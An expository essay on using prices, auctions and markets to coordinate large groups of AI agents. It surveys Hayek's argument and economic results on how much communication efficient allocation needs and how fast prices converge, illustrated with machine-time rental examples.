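# Prices and Markets as a Way to Coordinate Populations of AI Agents

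## How can prices coordinate many agents without a collective decision?

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that takes actions over many steps toward a goal. Companies now run such agents in groups, and the agents' actions have to fit together. For example, two agents may rewrite the same file, or five hundred may request the same machines at noon. Coordination overhead is the messages, computation and time needed to handle such conflicts and otherwise fit the agents' actions together. *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, Thomas Malone's 1987 comparison of firms with markets, separates coordination costs from production costs and vulnerability costs (roughly, the losses when a part fails or circumstances change), and examines the tradeoffs among them in each structure.

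Trading at prices is an old way to keep coordination overhead low. A price is what a buyer gives up, in money or some other accepted unit, for one unit of a good. A seller can post a price, or an auction can set one by collecting bids and applying a rule that determines who gets what and who pays how much. A market clears when the amount demanded at current prices equals the amount supplied. A price signal is a price change from which agents can learn how scarce a good has become without learning why.

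Price signals are the main reason to hope that a large population of AI agents could coordinate without a collective decision, meaning a vote, a leader's order or any other explicit procedure that settles what the group will do. If each agent responds to prices for its own reasons, the agents' plans might come to fit together.

### Hayek and the price of tin

The classic argument that prices can coordinate many agents without a collective decision comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek began by criticizing economists for focusing on how best to use given resources for given wants. That question is a matter of pure logic once somebody holds all the data, but nobody does. The facts are scattered in fragments among separate people, and some fragments contradict others.

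The knowledge Hayek had in mind is ordinary. Someone knows of a machine that stands idle half the day, and a shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. Economists now speak of private information, which is what one agent knows about its own costs, abilities or wants and others do not. Hayek's "particular circumstances of time and place" is slightly broader because it also covers what someone knows about other people's property, such as a neighbour's idle machine.

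Hayek gave two reasons for not sending all local knowledge to a central office. First, the office would receive it as statistics, and compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, which may be exactly the differences that matter for a given decision. Second, he argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that production keeps flowing because another supplier steps in at once when one fails to deliver. The decision therefore has to rest with the "man on the spot". But he sees only his own surroundings, so he needs information from outside to fit his choices into the larger pattern.

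Hayek argued that people need to know very little to coordinate through prices, and he used tin as an example. Suppose that somewhere in the world a new use for tin turns up, or a source of tin disappears. Either way, tin becomes more expensive, and its users learn from the price that they must economise. A few people who know of the new demand shift tin toward it. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those, and to everything people make from any of them. Tens of thousands of people use less tin "without an order being issued", although perhaps only a handful know the cause.

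The tin example is a thought experiment, and the article has no data on any actual tin market. Hayek's claim is also more modest than the article's reputation suggests. He said that the adjustments are probably never perfect, that the system works less well as prices grow more rigid, and that the wonder is that people "move in the right direction".

### The quarrel behind the article

Hayek was writing during a long argument about socialism. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) had argued that a state which owned all the factories could not tell whether a new railway was worth building. The railway would save some transport costs but use up labour, iron, coal and machines, and without money prices the state would have no common unit for comparing the saving with the expense. Mises also argued that the state could not solve this by having its departments charge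 each other, because no real price forms between a coal syndicate and an iron syndicate if neither owns its means of production.

Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, argued that planners could set prices themselves. He restated the method nearly thirty years later. Planners start from arbitrary prices, then raise a price when demand exceeds supply and lower it when supply exceeds demand, until the two match. Economists call this tâtonnement, French for groping. Lange conceded that he had assumed "without question" that the process would converge. By then he also thought it old-fashioned, since an electronic computer could solve the supply and demand equations in less than a second.

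Hayek's 1945 article also applies to that claim, though it was written earlier. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes him as moving the argument from solving a known optimisation problem to discovering and passing on knowledge that is scattered and often tacit. A faster computer solves the equations sooner but does not supply the data they need. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) recounts the century-long dispute. Claims that AI could do the planning have renewed it.

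Lange and Hayek both wanted prices to guide separate decisions, but they disagreed about who should set the prices. A company that runs a thousand agents and charges them internal credits for machine time is much closer to Lange's planning board than to Hayek's tin market.

### Tin for machines

Put computing time in the place of tin. Suppose 1,000 AI agents each want to rent one machine for the coming hour, and 1,000 machines are on offer at 2 dollars. The agents fall into three kinds:

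- 400 answer customers who are waiting on the line. Each would pay up to 10 dollars for the hour.
- 350 test software that has to ship tonight. Each would pay up to 4 dollars.
- 250 index old archives, a job that can wait until the evening. Each expects machines to cost 2 dollars then and puts the harm from the delay at 50 cents, so it will pay up to 2.50 now.

At 2 dollars everybody buys and the market clears. Then a data centre with 250 machines fails, leaving 750 machines for 1,000 requests, so the exchange raises the price in steps of 50 cents. At 2.50 dollars all 1,000 agents still want a machine. At 3 dollars the archive agents drop out, 750 requests remain for the 750 machines, and the market clears again. Any price above 2.50 and up to 4 dollars would have cleared it, but the exchange stopped at 3 because that was the first step in this range. An auction would give the same allocation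 if each agent bid the most it would pay and the 750 highest bids won.

An archive agent needed to know only the current price, what delay would cost it, and what it expected to pay in the evening. It did not need to know that a data centre had failed, or which one, and a sudden rush of new customers would have looked the same to it. Nor did it need to know how many other agents there were, what they were working on or how urgent their work was. It made room for the software tests without intending to help them.

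The tin story leaves out that the cause of a shortage matters when it helps predict how long the shortage will last. If repairs take two weeks, the evening price will not be 2 dollars, and the archive agent has based its decision on a bad forecast. The present price alone does not provide a forecast of the later price, but a market in machine time for later delivery could provide one as a second price.

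### Who must know what, and who waits for whom

A very common alternative to prices is an orchestrator, a central controller that splits a task, assigns the parts to agents and handles failures. *InconLens* (2026) describes such a controller as also monitoring progress and choosing whether to continue, revise the strategy or stop. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes the agents under the controller as idle until it gives them a subtask. Agents could also discuss what to do, or vote.

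| | Who must know what | Who waits for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The orchestrator needs the whole task, what each agent can do and how far each has got. An agent needs its own assignment. | Agents wait for assignments. The orchestrator waits for whichever agent holds up the next step. |
| Discussion or vote | Every agent needs the proposals and, in a discussion, the others' reasons as well. | Everyone waits for the last speaker or ballot, or at least for a quorum. |
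| Market | An agent needs its own costs and wants and the current price. An exchange needs the bids, without the reasons behind them. | A buyer waits for a price and for delivery. It does not wait for other buyers to agree. |

Discussion takes far more messages than the other two. If 1,000 agents each send one report to an orchestrator and get one instruction back, the total is 2,000 messages. If every agent has to hear from every other, one round takes 999,000. Agreement seems to need something like the larger number, since *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports that agents reached consensus consistently only when every agent was linked to every other.

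A market with a central exchange needs as many messages as an orchestrator, since 1,000 bids in and 1,000 prices out make 2,000, but its messages are easier to process. In the outage, an orchestrator would have had to find out how urgent each of 1,000 jobs was and interpret the answers, while the exchange received numbers and sorted them.

A central orchestrator still has advantages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off in terms borrowed from computer networks. A central leader sends communication through fewer channels and lets only one agent change a shared file at a time, but because it fixes the assignments, one slow agent can delay the whole team. Agents that choose their own work can work around a slow one, but they send more messages and clash more often over the same files. In the paper's experiments, teams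 of one to five agents worked on twenty programming subtasks, and the self-organised teams ran into conflicts, communication overhead and delays from slow members. Those agents coordinated by talking, without prices, so the experiments show which problems a market would have to reduce, but not whether it would.

Some waiting is inherent in the task, and no form of coordination can remove it. Mieczkowski and colleagues describe this limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s workers can finish it at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. When p is one half, even an unlimited number of agents can at most double the speed. An agent may learn from a price that its turn is valuable, but it still cannot test code that another agent has yet to write.

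Another advantage of an orchestrator is that it can check agents' work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On the researchers' measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked in isolation and the system merely pooled their outputs, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work first. None of the team structures was a market, but unchecked errors are a concern in markets too, because a winning bid shows only what an agent would charge for a job, not whether it will do the job correctly.

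### What a market takes for granted

The outage story assumed that somebody owned the machines and could refuse to hand them over. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) includes this assumption in its short reconstruction of Hayek, which says that prices coordinate people without anyone surveying the whole, given defined property laws and individual freedom. For AI agents, most of the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions. If one company owns both the machines and the agents, its internal prices resemble those of Mises's coal and iron syndicates. Mises accepted that a state enterprise inside a market economy can calculate, because it can use prices from the market around it. A company that rents its machines from a cloud provider can do the same for the machines, but no outside market provides a price for a half-finished draft that one agent passes to another.

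The agents also had budgets. An archive agent that could spend without limit would have no reason to drop out at 3 dollars, or even at 300. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) makes this point against planners in general, arguing that true preferences and costs cannot be discovered unless the people reporting them face a binding budget. If 1,000 agents are asked, at no charge, whether their work is urgent, each has a reason to say yes. The paper presents this as an argument rather than a theorem, and says that a demonstrated method of getting honest reports without such a constraint would refute it. Budgets also shape the outcome. The 350 testing agents kept their machines because someone had given them enough money to pay 3 dollars, and if whoever set their budgets misjudged how much the tests mattered, the market's allocation of machines reflected that mistake.

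A market also needs enforcement, since a seller might take the 3 dollars and give the machine to somebody else, and it needs a common unit of account. If one provider wants dollars and another wants storage space, the archive agent can't easily compare buying now with buying tonight, which is a small version of the railway problem.

Someone has to set the market's rules before the first trade. Hayek thought that people had stumbled on the price system without designing it, but a population of AI agents has not had centuries to develop one, so its developers will have to choose the rules deliberately. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025), which applies Hayek's reasoning to AI agents, still places them under a planner that governs how they interact and how resources circulate. The agents in the outage example did not need a group decision about who would give up a machine, but they traded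 under rules that someone had already chosen.

### Adjusting to each other and acting together

Tin users and archive agents are examples of mutual adjustment, in which agents fit their separate plans to one another, each for its own reasons. Hayek gave a good reason to believe that prices bring this about with little communication, but he didn't measure how much is needed. Later theorems established how little agents need to communicate, and under what conditions.

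A different and much stronger claim is that prices can bring about joint action, in which many agents contribute to one outcome that succeeds only if enough of them take part. Hayek's remark that the whole "acts as one market" makes the two claims easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when a few agents fail to respond. Had ten archive agents ignored the price rise and kept bidding, there would have been a small shortage, with 760 requests for 750 machines, and the 240 agents that dropped out would still have freed 240 machines.

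Suppose the same 250 archive agents could move their indexes to a new shared format, which is useless unless at least 200 of them switch. If only 190 switch, they will have paid for the move and gained nothing. An agent deciding whether to switch needs to know what the others will do, and it can't learn that from the price of a machine-hour, whether that price is 2 dollars or 3. A contract written for the purpose might provide this information, but the tin example gives no reason to expect an ordinary price to do so.

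## How much do agents have to communicate for prices to work?

Hayek compared the price system with only one alternative, a central office that collects all the information. To show that prices need little communication, someone had to define a way to measure it and then compare prices with every other possible procedure. The economist Leonid Hurwicz began this work in 1960 by describing an economic system as an exchange of messages that continues until the messages stop changing. A fixed rule then turns the final messages into trades. Markets, planning boards and committees all fit this description, so a theorem about such exchanges applies to all of them.

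An exchange's message space is the set of messages on which it might settle. Economists measure communication by how many independent numbers are needed to identify one message in that space, so a final message listing three prices counts as three. Hurwicz also required each agent to respond only to the messages it receives and to its own private information. Economists call this condition privacy. The name is slightly misleading, because an agent can't start out knowing what the others know but may reveal everything it knows itself.

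Counting the numbers in a message would be meaningless if agents could pack several numbers into one. They could do this by putting the digits of one number in the odd places and the digits of another in the even places, so in principle one very long number could describe a whole economy. Theorists rule out such codes with continuity conditions, such as requiring that a small error in a message cause only a small error in its meaning.

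### Checking an allocation and finding one

Most of the theorems count the numbers needed to verify that an allocation is efficient. Suppose an oracle knows everyone's private information, and so knows an efficient allocation, but has to prove to an outsider that it is efficient. The oracle announces a message, and each agent accepts or rejects it using only its own private information. If the message is well chosen, acceptance by all the agents proves that the allocation is efficient. In the outage example, the oracle could announce that machines cost 3 dollars and that the customer-service and testing agents get one each. Each agent then checks that, at that price, it prefers what the announcement gives it to the alternative.

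Finding the allocation is harder because there is no oracle, so the agents have to reach the right message step by step, as in Lange's tâtonnement. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) gives a simple example in which one item is sold to agents who value it at between 1 and 2 dollars. A single price is enough to verify who should get it. To find the winner to the nearest cent, 1,000 agents could each send a sealed 7-bit bid, for a total of 7,000 bits. They could instead answer "in" or "out" as the price rises cent by cent, which might take 100,000 bits.

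Finding an efficient allocation takes at least as much communication as verifying one. Given any procedure that finds an efficient allocation, the oracle could read out the full transcript and let each agent check its own messages. How much more communication finding takes depends partly on how many rounds prices need to settle.

### Nine numbers per agent

The classic count of how much agents must communicate is for agents who each start with a stock of goods and trade with one another. It assumes that the goods are divisible, that there are no externalities (each agent cares only about what it ends up with), and that preferences are convex, which means that an agent who likes two bundles equally well likes a mixture of them at least as much. An allocation is efficient if no other allocation would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

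Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, worked out how many numbers the competitive process needs under these assumptions. With 1,000 agents and 10 goods, 9 prices are enough because only relative prices matter. Each agent's trades also take only 9 numbers, because the agent must pay for what it buys with what it sells, so the first 9 determine the tenth. The last agent's trades follow from everyone else's, since total purchases of each good equal total sales. The process therefore needs 9 prices and 999 × 9 = 8,991 trade quantities, or 9,000 numbers in total. For n agents and L goods, the total is (L − 1) + (n − 1)(L − 1) = n(L − 1).

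If each of 1,000 agents negotiated with every other, there would be 499,500 pairs, and settling 9 quantities per pair would take about 4.5 million numbers. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the population, while the market uses 9 numbers per agent at any population size.

A planner who asks all the agents for their preferences is a fairer comparison for the market than negotiation between every pair. Whether the planner needs more communication than the market depends on how complicated the agents are. With Cobb-Douglas preferences, a simple case, an agent's utility is the product of its quantities of the ten goods, each raised to a fixed power. Only the relative sizes of the ten powers matter, so 9 numbers describe an agent's tastes completely. A planner who already knew the stocks could collect 9,000 numbers from 1,000 such agents and compute an efficient allocation,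 so prices would not reduce communication. They do reduce it when preferences are more complicated. If an AI agent's demand for machines depends on the state of a large codebase, describing that demand might take thousands of numbers, while the market would still settle on 9 relative prices.

Mount and Reiter proved that no procedure can use messages with fewer than n(L − 1) dimensions, given privacy, their continuity conditions and the requirement that the procedure can reach every efficient allocation after a suitable redistribution of the initial stocks. Hurwicz reached a similar result independently. The argument relies on privacy, which means that each agent responds only to its own information. Suppose that the same final message, with the same trades, could occur in two economies that need different prices. The message would then also be acceptable in a mixed economy, with one agent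 from the first economy and the rest from the second. The procedure would prescribe the same trades there, although the agents would value the goods at different rates and could gain by trading further. Economies that need different prices therefore need different messages. Cobb-Douglas economies alone require enough different messages to fill n(L − 1) dimensions, so a procedure that also handles other preferences needs at least that many dimensions.

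The outcome has to meet some condition besides efficiency, because giving everything to agent 1 is efficient and takes no communication. Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, ruled this out by guaranteeing each agent a minimum, and again got exactly n(L − 1), without the older continuity restrictions on procedures.

Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, proved that no other procedure can work equally well with 9,000 numbers if it must be efficient, respect privacy, and leave every agent at least as well off as it was with its initial stock. The proof also needs stronger continuity conditions than Mount and Reiter's. The theorem fails without the guarantee that no agent ends up worse off. In Jordan's counterexample, each agent trades as if its taste for the first good were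 twice as strong as it is. The result is still efficient and takes just as few numbers, but it is not the competitive outcome.

Jordan also calculated how much communication is needed to choose, among the efficient allocations that leave nobody worse off, the one with the highest sum of the logarithms of the agents' utilities. This more ambitious goal requires nL numbers, or 10,000 instead of 9,000. That is only one more number per agent for some control over who gains most, but it is still more information than competitive prices can convey.

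### Why an efficient procedure has to reveal prices

AI agents often have preferences that violate the assumptions behind the 9,000 figure. A training run may need 64 machines at once and be worth nothing with 32, so buying 32 is worse than buying either 64 or none. Items may also be indivisible and all different, like the modules of a program.

Nisan and Segal dropped both convexity and divisibility, and assumed instead that each agent can put a money value on every allocation and that money can change hands. An efficient allocation is then one with the highest total value. They also allowed more complex prices than those in the tin market. Each agent may face its own price list, and two machines need not cost twice as much as one. Prices support an allocation if, at those prices, no agent would prefer another allocation and no other allocation would earn the seller more. Their main theorem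 is that any communication that establishes an efficient allocation also reveals prices that support it.

A case with one machine shows why. Suppose that after some messages, an outsider knows only that a customer-service agent values the machine at 7 dollars or more and a testing agent values it at 5 dollars or less. This proves that the customer-service agent should get the machine. It also gives a price that works, because at any price from 5 to 7 dollars the customer-service agent is willing to buy and the testing agent is willing to go without. If the outsider knew only that the customer-service agent's value was at least 5 dollars and the testing agent's was at most 7, no single price would be sure to work. The outsider also couldn't prove who should get the machine, because the testing agent might value it at 7 dollars and the customer-service agent at only 5.

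The general proof builds prices from whatever messages the agents exchanged. Call the proposed allocation k\* and some alternative k. Agent i would have sent the same messages under a whole range of valuations, and its price for k is the most that it could gain, under any valuation in that range, by moving from k\* to k:

p_i(k) = the largest possible value of u_i(k) − u_i(k\*)

The price of k\* is then zero. No agent wants to move at these prices, because moving costs an agent at least as much as it gains. It remains to show that the prices of k add up to zero or less, so that the seller can't earn more from k. By privacy, each agent's messages depend only on its own valuation, so the valuations that make k most attractive to each agent could all occur together. The messages establish that k\* is efficient even in that case, so the largest gains, which are the prices of k, can't add up to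 more than zero.

The proof doesn't assume that agents are selfish. A company whose agents were all perfectly honest and devoted to one goal would still have to uncover supporting prices to know that it had divided its machines in the best way. Likewise, an orchestrator that has found the best allocation has gathered enough information to write down supporting prices, even if it never does so and nobody pays anything. The theorem therefore doesn't favour Hayek's traders over Lange's planning board, because the same information has to be revealed whoever collects it.

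### A billion prices

With 30 different items, supporting prices can become useless in practice. An agent may care about any combination of the items, and there are 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 combinations that contain at least one. Nisan and Segal proved that in the worst case an efficient procedure has to communicate a price for each of them.

All of these prices are necessary. Suppose one agent has an arbitrary valuation, and a second agent values each bundle at exactly what the first, holding all the items, would lose by giving it up. Every division of the items then has the same total value, so there is no range of workable prices like the one between 5 and 7 dollars. The supporting price of each bundle has to equal the first agent's value for it. Since that agent could have any valuation, the message has to be as long as a complete description of the valuation.

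One likely reason agents have to communicate so much is complements, meaning goods or tasks that are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If a database and the program that queries it are worthless apart, separate prices are little help to an agent deciding what to pay for both. But efficiency can still require at least 155 million numbers for 30 items when there are no complements. This can happen even if valuations are submodular, which means that an item adds no more value to a bundle than it would add to any smaller part of that bundle.

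A stronger condition, called substitutes, does solve it. Under this condition, when the prices of some items rise, an agent never drops an item whose own price stayed the same. An agent can violate this condition even if no items are complements. For example, an agent has a job worth 10 dollars. One large machine can do the whole job, or two small machines can each do half, worth 5 dollars. The large machine costs 6 dollars and the small ones 2 dollars each, so the agent rents both small ones and is 6 dollars ahead. Then the price of one small machine rises to 7 dollars. The agent now does best by renting the large machine, which leaves it 4 dollars ahead, so it drops both small ones, including the one whose price stayed the same. The small machines were not complements, since together they were worth 5 plus 5 dollars, but raising the price of one still made the agent drop the other.

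When all the agents have substitutes valuations, one price per item is enough. Nisan and Segal also describe a procedure that finds these prices, and the communication it needs grows only polynomially with the number of agents, items and digits of precision.

| How agents value 30 items | Numbers needed for full efficiency, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Substitutes | 30 |
| Identical items, so that only the quantity matters | at least 30 |
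| Each additional item adds no more than it would to a smaller bundle | at least 155 million |
| No restriction | at least 1.07 billion |

The row on identical items allows for all-or-nothing jobs like the 64-machine training run. Nisan and Segal show that agents can communicate far less in this case if they accept a small loss of value. Each agent rounds its values to a few steps and reports only how many machines it needs to reach each step. Each of those reports takes about 10 bits with 1,000 machines on offer, and about 20 bits with a million. Jobs that need many machines at once are therefore not a major obstacle to a market, as long as the machines are interchangeable.

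Accepting a loss helps much less when the items differ and valuations are unrestricted. With two agents, selling all the items as a single lot to the higher bidder guarantees at least half of the possible value. Guaranteeing more than half with 40 items requires the agents to communicate at least 138 billion bits. Nisan and Segal calculate that typing this much would take 164 years, but AI agents could send it in under two and a half minutes over a connection that carries a billion bits per second. With 60 items, the same connection would need more than three and a half years.

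Segal mentions that agents also need effort to work out their own preferences, and for AI agents this may be a tighter limit than transmission. If a language model needs one second to judge what a bundle of tasks is worth to it, judging a billion bundles would take more than 30 years.

These are worst cases. Nisan and Segal also found probability distributions for which even the average amount of communication grows exponentially, but they did not claim that those distributions are realistic. They compared their result to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system works well for all possible preferences, though some voting systems are still useful in practice. They concluded that an auction's designer should say for which valuations it works.

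### Budget sets without money

Prices matter because they limit what an agent can choose. Segal generalised the theorem by working directly with the set of options open to an agent, its budget set, which need not involve money. An oracle proposes an outcome and gives each agent a budget set, and the outcome is verified if every agent confirms that nothing in its set is better.

Segal identified exactly which social goals can be achieved only by procedures that reveal budget sets of this kind. They are the goals with a property Segal called intersection monotonicity. Suppose each agent's preferences could be any in some range, and an outcome x meets the goal whichever they are. Each agent then has a set of options that it ranks no higher than x throughout its range. The goal has the property if x also meets it under any other preferences in which each agent ranks the options in its set no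 higher than x. Efficiency, approximate efficiency, freedom from envy and stable matching all have this property.

Stable matching is perhaps the most useful of these for AI agents, since a platform may want to match agents with clients without charging anyone. A matching is stable if no client and agent (or group of agents) would rather deal with each other than keep their current matches. To verify that a matching is stable, it is enough to put each unmatched pair in the budget set of either the client or the agent, who then confirms that it prefers its current match. For 100 agents and 100 clients, this takes about 10,000 yes-or-no choices, whereas a single client's full preferences could cover all 2^100 possible teams of agents. If preferences also satisfy a version of the substitutes condition, the deferred acceptance algorithm, in which one side makes offers and the other holds on to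 the best so far, finds a stable matching with only slightly more communication than verifying one.

Money helps in other cases. When agents may have any preferences, dividing indivisible goods efficiently without leaving any agent worse off than before is hard in Segal's sense, because it takes about as much communication as having every agent describe its preferences in full.

### One round of requests

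The counts for verification leave out the rounds of adjustment that a market may need before it reaches the right prices. A large enough population may be able to skip these rounds. Groves and Hart (1982), in *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, studied a team of many firms and one resource allocator. Each firm sends a single demand, calculated only from local information. The allocator gives each firm what it asked for until the resources run out, and the remaining firms get nothing.

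Groves and Hart proved that, if demands are suitably calculated, then as the number of firms grows, output per firm approaches the best that any procedure could achieve, even one in which the firms exchange all their information. They obtained a similar result, under stronger convexity conditions, for firms that maximise profit at prices that do not clear the market, so a somewhat wrong price can still be good enough.

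For 1,000 agents and 10 resources, one round of demands takes 10,000 numbers, slightly more than the 9,000 in Mount and Reiter's count. But it saves time, because no agent has to wait for a price and then revise its request. One round is enough, probably because individual surprises average out in a large group. If so, the method should do worse when the same surprise affects every agent at once, as the data-centre failure did. Output per firm can also be good while an agent at the end of the queue gets nothing.

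### When agents may lie

Everything so far assumed that agents report honestly. Selfish agents may exaggerate, so the system may need payments that make honesty worthwhile. Someone then has to gather the information needed to calculate those payments.

Nisan and Segal describe a scheme in which the agents first find the efficient allocation. Each agent then reports how much it values its share and receives a payment equal to the sum of what all the others reported. Every agent's total gain equals the total value of the allocation, so none can benefit by steering the group to a different allocation. The scheme needs only one more number per agent, but it is very expensive. If 1,000 agents create 5,000 dollars of value in total, the organiser pays out 4,995,000 dollars.

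The organiser can recover the money without weakening the incentive by charging each agent a fee equal to the value that the others could have achieved without it. The fee and the payment together form the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, under which each agent's net payment equals the loss that its presence causes the others. To calculate the fees, the organiser may have to solve the allocation problem again without each agent in turn. With N agents, this multiplies the communication by at most N + 1, or 1,001 for 1,000 agents.

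The burden is often much smaller. *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2008) showed that VCG payments require no additional communication when there is a single item for sale, or when there are many items and each agent wants at most one. The outage example is the second case. If any of the 750 winners had stayed away, its machine would have gone to an archive agent that valued it at 2.50 dollars, so every winner pays 2.50 dollars and only that price has to be announced.

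Agents have to communicate more if each may want several machines. Lahaie and Parkes considered identical units whose value to an agent declines with each additional one. A single price is enough to verify that the allocation is efficient, but when there are more agents than units, verifying the VCG payments takes as many numbers as there are units. With 750 machines and 1,000 agents, that means 750 numbers instead of one. The payments take more numbers because if an agent with fifty machines had stayed away, the machines might have gone to fifty different agents, and its payment depends on how much each of them would have gained. Still, 750 numbers is far fewer than a billion bundle prices.

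### Which tasks suit prices

AI agents can coordinate through prices with little communication when they compete for interchangeable resources, such as machine-hours of one type, storage or network capacity. They can also do so when the items differ but each agent takes at most one, as when agents in a pool each take one support ticket.

Splitting up one large piece of work can be much harder. Suppose a company wants to divide a program's 30 modules among its agents. An agent that writes the login module may be able to write the account module with half the usual work, because it already knows the data format, and there may be dozens of such links between modules. The work a module takes then depends on which other modules the agent gets, and a list of 30 prices, one per module, can't express that.

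The company could sort the modules into five packages beforehand, which leaves only 31 combinations to price. But it would have to know which modules belong together, and that is part of the private information the prices were supposed to reveal. If it sorts them badly, bidding on the packages can't correct the mistake.

Agents can also get by with little communication if each wants just one particular set of modules, perhaps because it specialises in payments or in search. Each agent then submits one short bid naming the set and a price, so 1,000 agents need only 1,000 bids. The hard part becomes computation, because someone still has to pick the best combination of non-overlapping bids. This problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Nisan and Segal nevertheless judged communication the worse bottleneck in practice, since by 2006 software could already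 find the exact optimum for hundreds of items and thousands of bids.

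## How quickly do prices settle after something changes?

A market can be slow even when it needs few messages, because agents may have to wait for a new price between messages. In the outage example, the exchange raised the price in steps of 50 cents and cleared the market after two steps. Steps of one cent would have taken 51 rounds. With steps of 3 dollars, the exchange would never have cleared the market. The price would have jumped to 5 dollars, at which only the 400 customer-service agents would still have wanted a machine and 350 machines would have been idle. It would then have dropped back to 2 dollars, at which there were too few machines, and kept alternating between the two prices.

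### One price

Lange's tâtonnement has a standard mathematical form in which the price moves further when the gap between demand and supply is larger:

p(t+1) = p(t) + k z(p(t))

Here p(t) is the price in round t, and z is excess demand (demand minus supply). The step size k is how many dollars the price moves for each unit of excess demand.

Suppose that at a price of p dollars buyers want 120 − 8p machines and sellers offer 12p. Excess demand is then z = 120 − 20p, and the market clears at 6 dollars with 72 machines sold. If the price starts at 10 dollars, sellers offer 120 machines and buyers want only 40, so the price has to fall. Putting z into the rule and subtracting 6 from both sides gives

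p(t+1) − 6 = (1 − 20k)(p(t) − 6)

so every round multiplies the error by 1 − 20k. What happens next depends entirely on k.

| Step size k | Error multiplied by | Price in rounds 0 to 4 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 10, 6.80, 6.16, 6.03, 6.01 |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 10, 2.80, 8.56, 3.95, 7.64 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 10, 1.20, 11.76, −0.91, 14.29 |

With k = 0.04, the price is within a cent of 6 dollars after four rounds. With k = 0.09, it swings above and below 6 dollars and takes 27 rounds to get as close. With k = 0.11, each swing is larger than the one before, and by the third round the price is below zero. If the exchange doesn't let the price fall below zero, the price ends up alternating between 0 and 13.20 dollars.

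Any step below 0.1 eventually brings the price to 6 dollars, and a step of 0.05 does so in one round. But to choose that step, the exchange would have to know the 20 in the formula, which measures how strongly all the traders together respond to a price change and depends on their private information. If the number of traders doubles, the 20 becomes 40, and a step of 0.09, which used to settle, now multiplies the error by −2.6 each round. Dividing the step by the number of traders solves this only if the newcomers respond to prices much as the others do.

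### Many prices at once

With several goods, the exchange applies the same rule to each price, and the prices affect one another. Arrow, Block and Hurwicz proved in 1959 that continuously adjusting prices reach equilibrium from any starting point if the goods are gross substitutes, which means that a rise in the price of one good increases demand for every other. If prices move in jumps, the steps must also be small enough. Roughly, an error in one price pushes the others off in the same direction, but the effect weakens as it spreads.

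Without gross substitutes the prices may never settle. Herbert Scarf gave the classic example in 1960. Put in terms of computing, it has three agents:

- One owns a unit of processor time and wants processor time and memory in equal amounts.
- One owns a unit of memory and wants memory and storage in equal amounts.
- One owns a unit of storage and wants storage and processor time in equal amounts.

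The market clears when all three prices are equal, and each agent then sells half of what it owns. But suppose processor time starts out expensive. Its owner is rich and buys a lot of memory, so the price of memory rises. The memory owner becomes rich and pushes up the price of storage, and then the storage owner pushes up the price of processor time.

A short calculation shows that this cycle never ends. Each agent spends exactly what it earns, so the excess demands, each multiplied by its price, add up to zero. If prices adjust continuously, the sum of the squared prices therefore stays constant. In Scarf's example, the product of the three prices also stays constant. If the squares add up to 3, the equilibrium prices are 1 dollar each and their product is 1. Any other three prices with the same sum of squares have a smaller product. A market that starts with a smaller product therefore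 can't reach equilibrium, and faster agents would only speed up the cycle.

Scarf's agents earn their income by selling goods, so every price change also changes somebody's income. In a Fisher market, buyers have fixed amounts of money. *Amortized Analysis of Asynchronous Price Dynamics* (Cole, 2018) proves that tâtonnement converges in Fisher markets even when buyers want goods in fixed proportions, as Scarf's agents do. A company that gives each of its AI agents a fixed budget of credits for machine time has set up something close to a Fisher market, so it avoids the feedback from prices to incomes that keeps Scarf's prices moving.

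Cole's result also covers sellers that change their prices at different times, without a common clock. According to *Balancing the Robustness and Convergence of Tatonnement* (2019), Cole and Fleischer were the first to show that such a distributed process can converge fast, for a class of Fisher markets with gross substitutes. They argued that realistic price changes have to come from trade at the wrong prices, because such trade produces the gluts and shortages that sellers respond to. They therefore studied an "ongoing market" that repeats while its prices adjust. *Discrete Price Updates Yield Fast Convergence in Ongoing Markets with Finite Warehouses* (2010) covers sellers that can hold only a limited stock. Even this assumes more storage than sellers of machine time have, since they can't store unused hours, though a queue of waiting jobs can partly replace a warehouse.

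When buyers regard goods as interchangeable at a fixed rate, the best guarantee before 2019 was that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. At that rate, cutting the error to a thousandth could take about a thousand rounds. *Balancing the Robustness and Convergence of Tatonnement* improved the guarantee to an error that shrinks by a constant factor each round, provided an approximate equilibrium is acceptable. If that factor were one half, ten rounds would achieve the same reduction.

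No such guarantee is likely to hold for all markets. Codenotti, Saberi and colleagues showed in 2006 that economies like Scarf's, with more agents and goods, can encode any two-player game. Finding equilibrium prices is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. No known algorithm does that quickly for every large game. Decentralising the work doesn't help, because if the traders are programs, one large computer could simulate all their bids, and a market that always settled quickly would itself be a quick algorithm. Like the billion bundle prices, these are worst cases that arise when agents need particular combinations of goods.

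### Trading before the price settles

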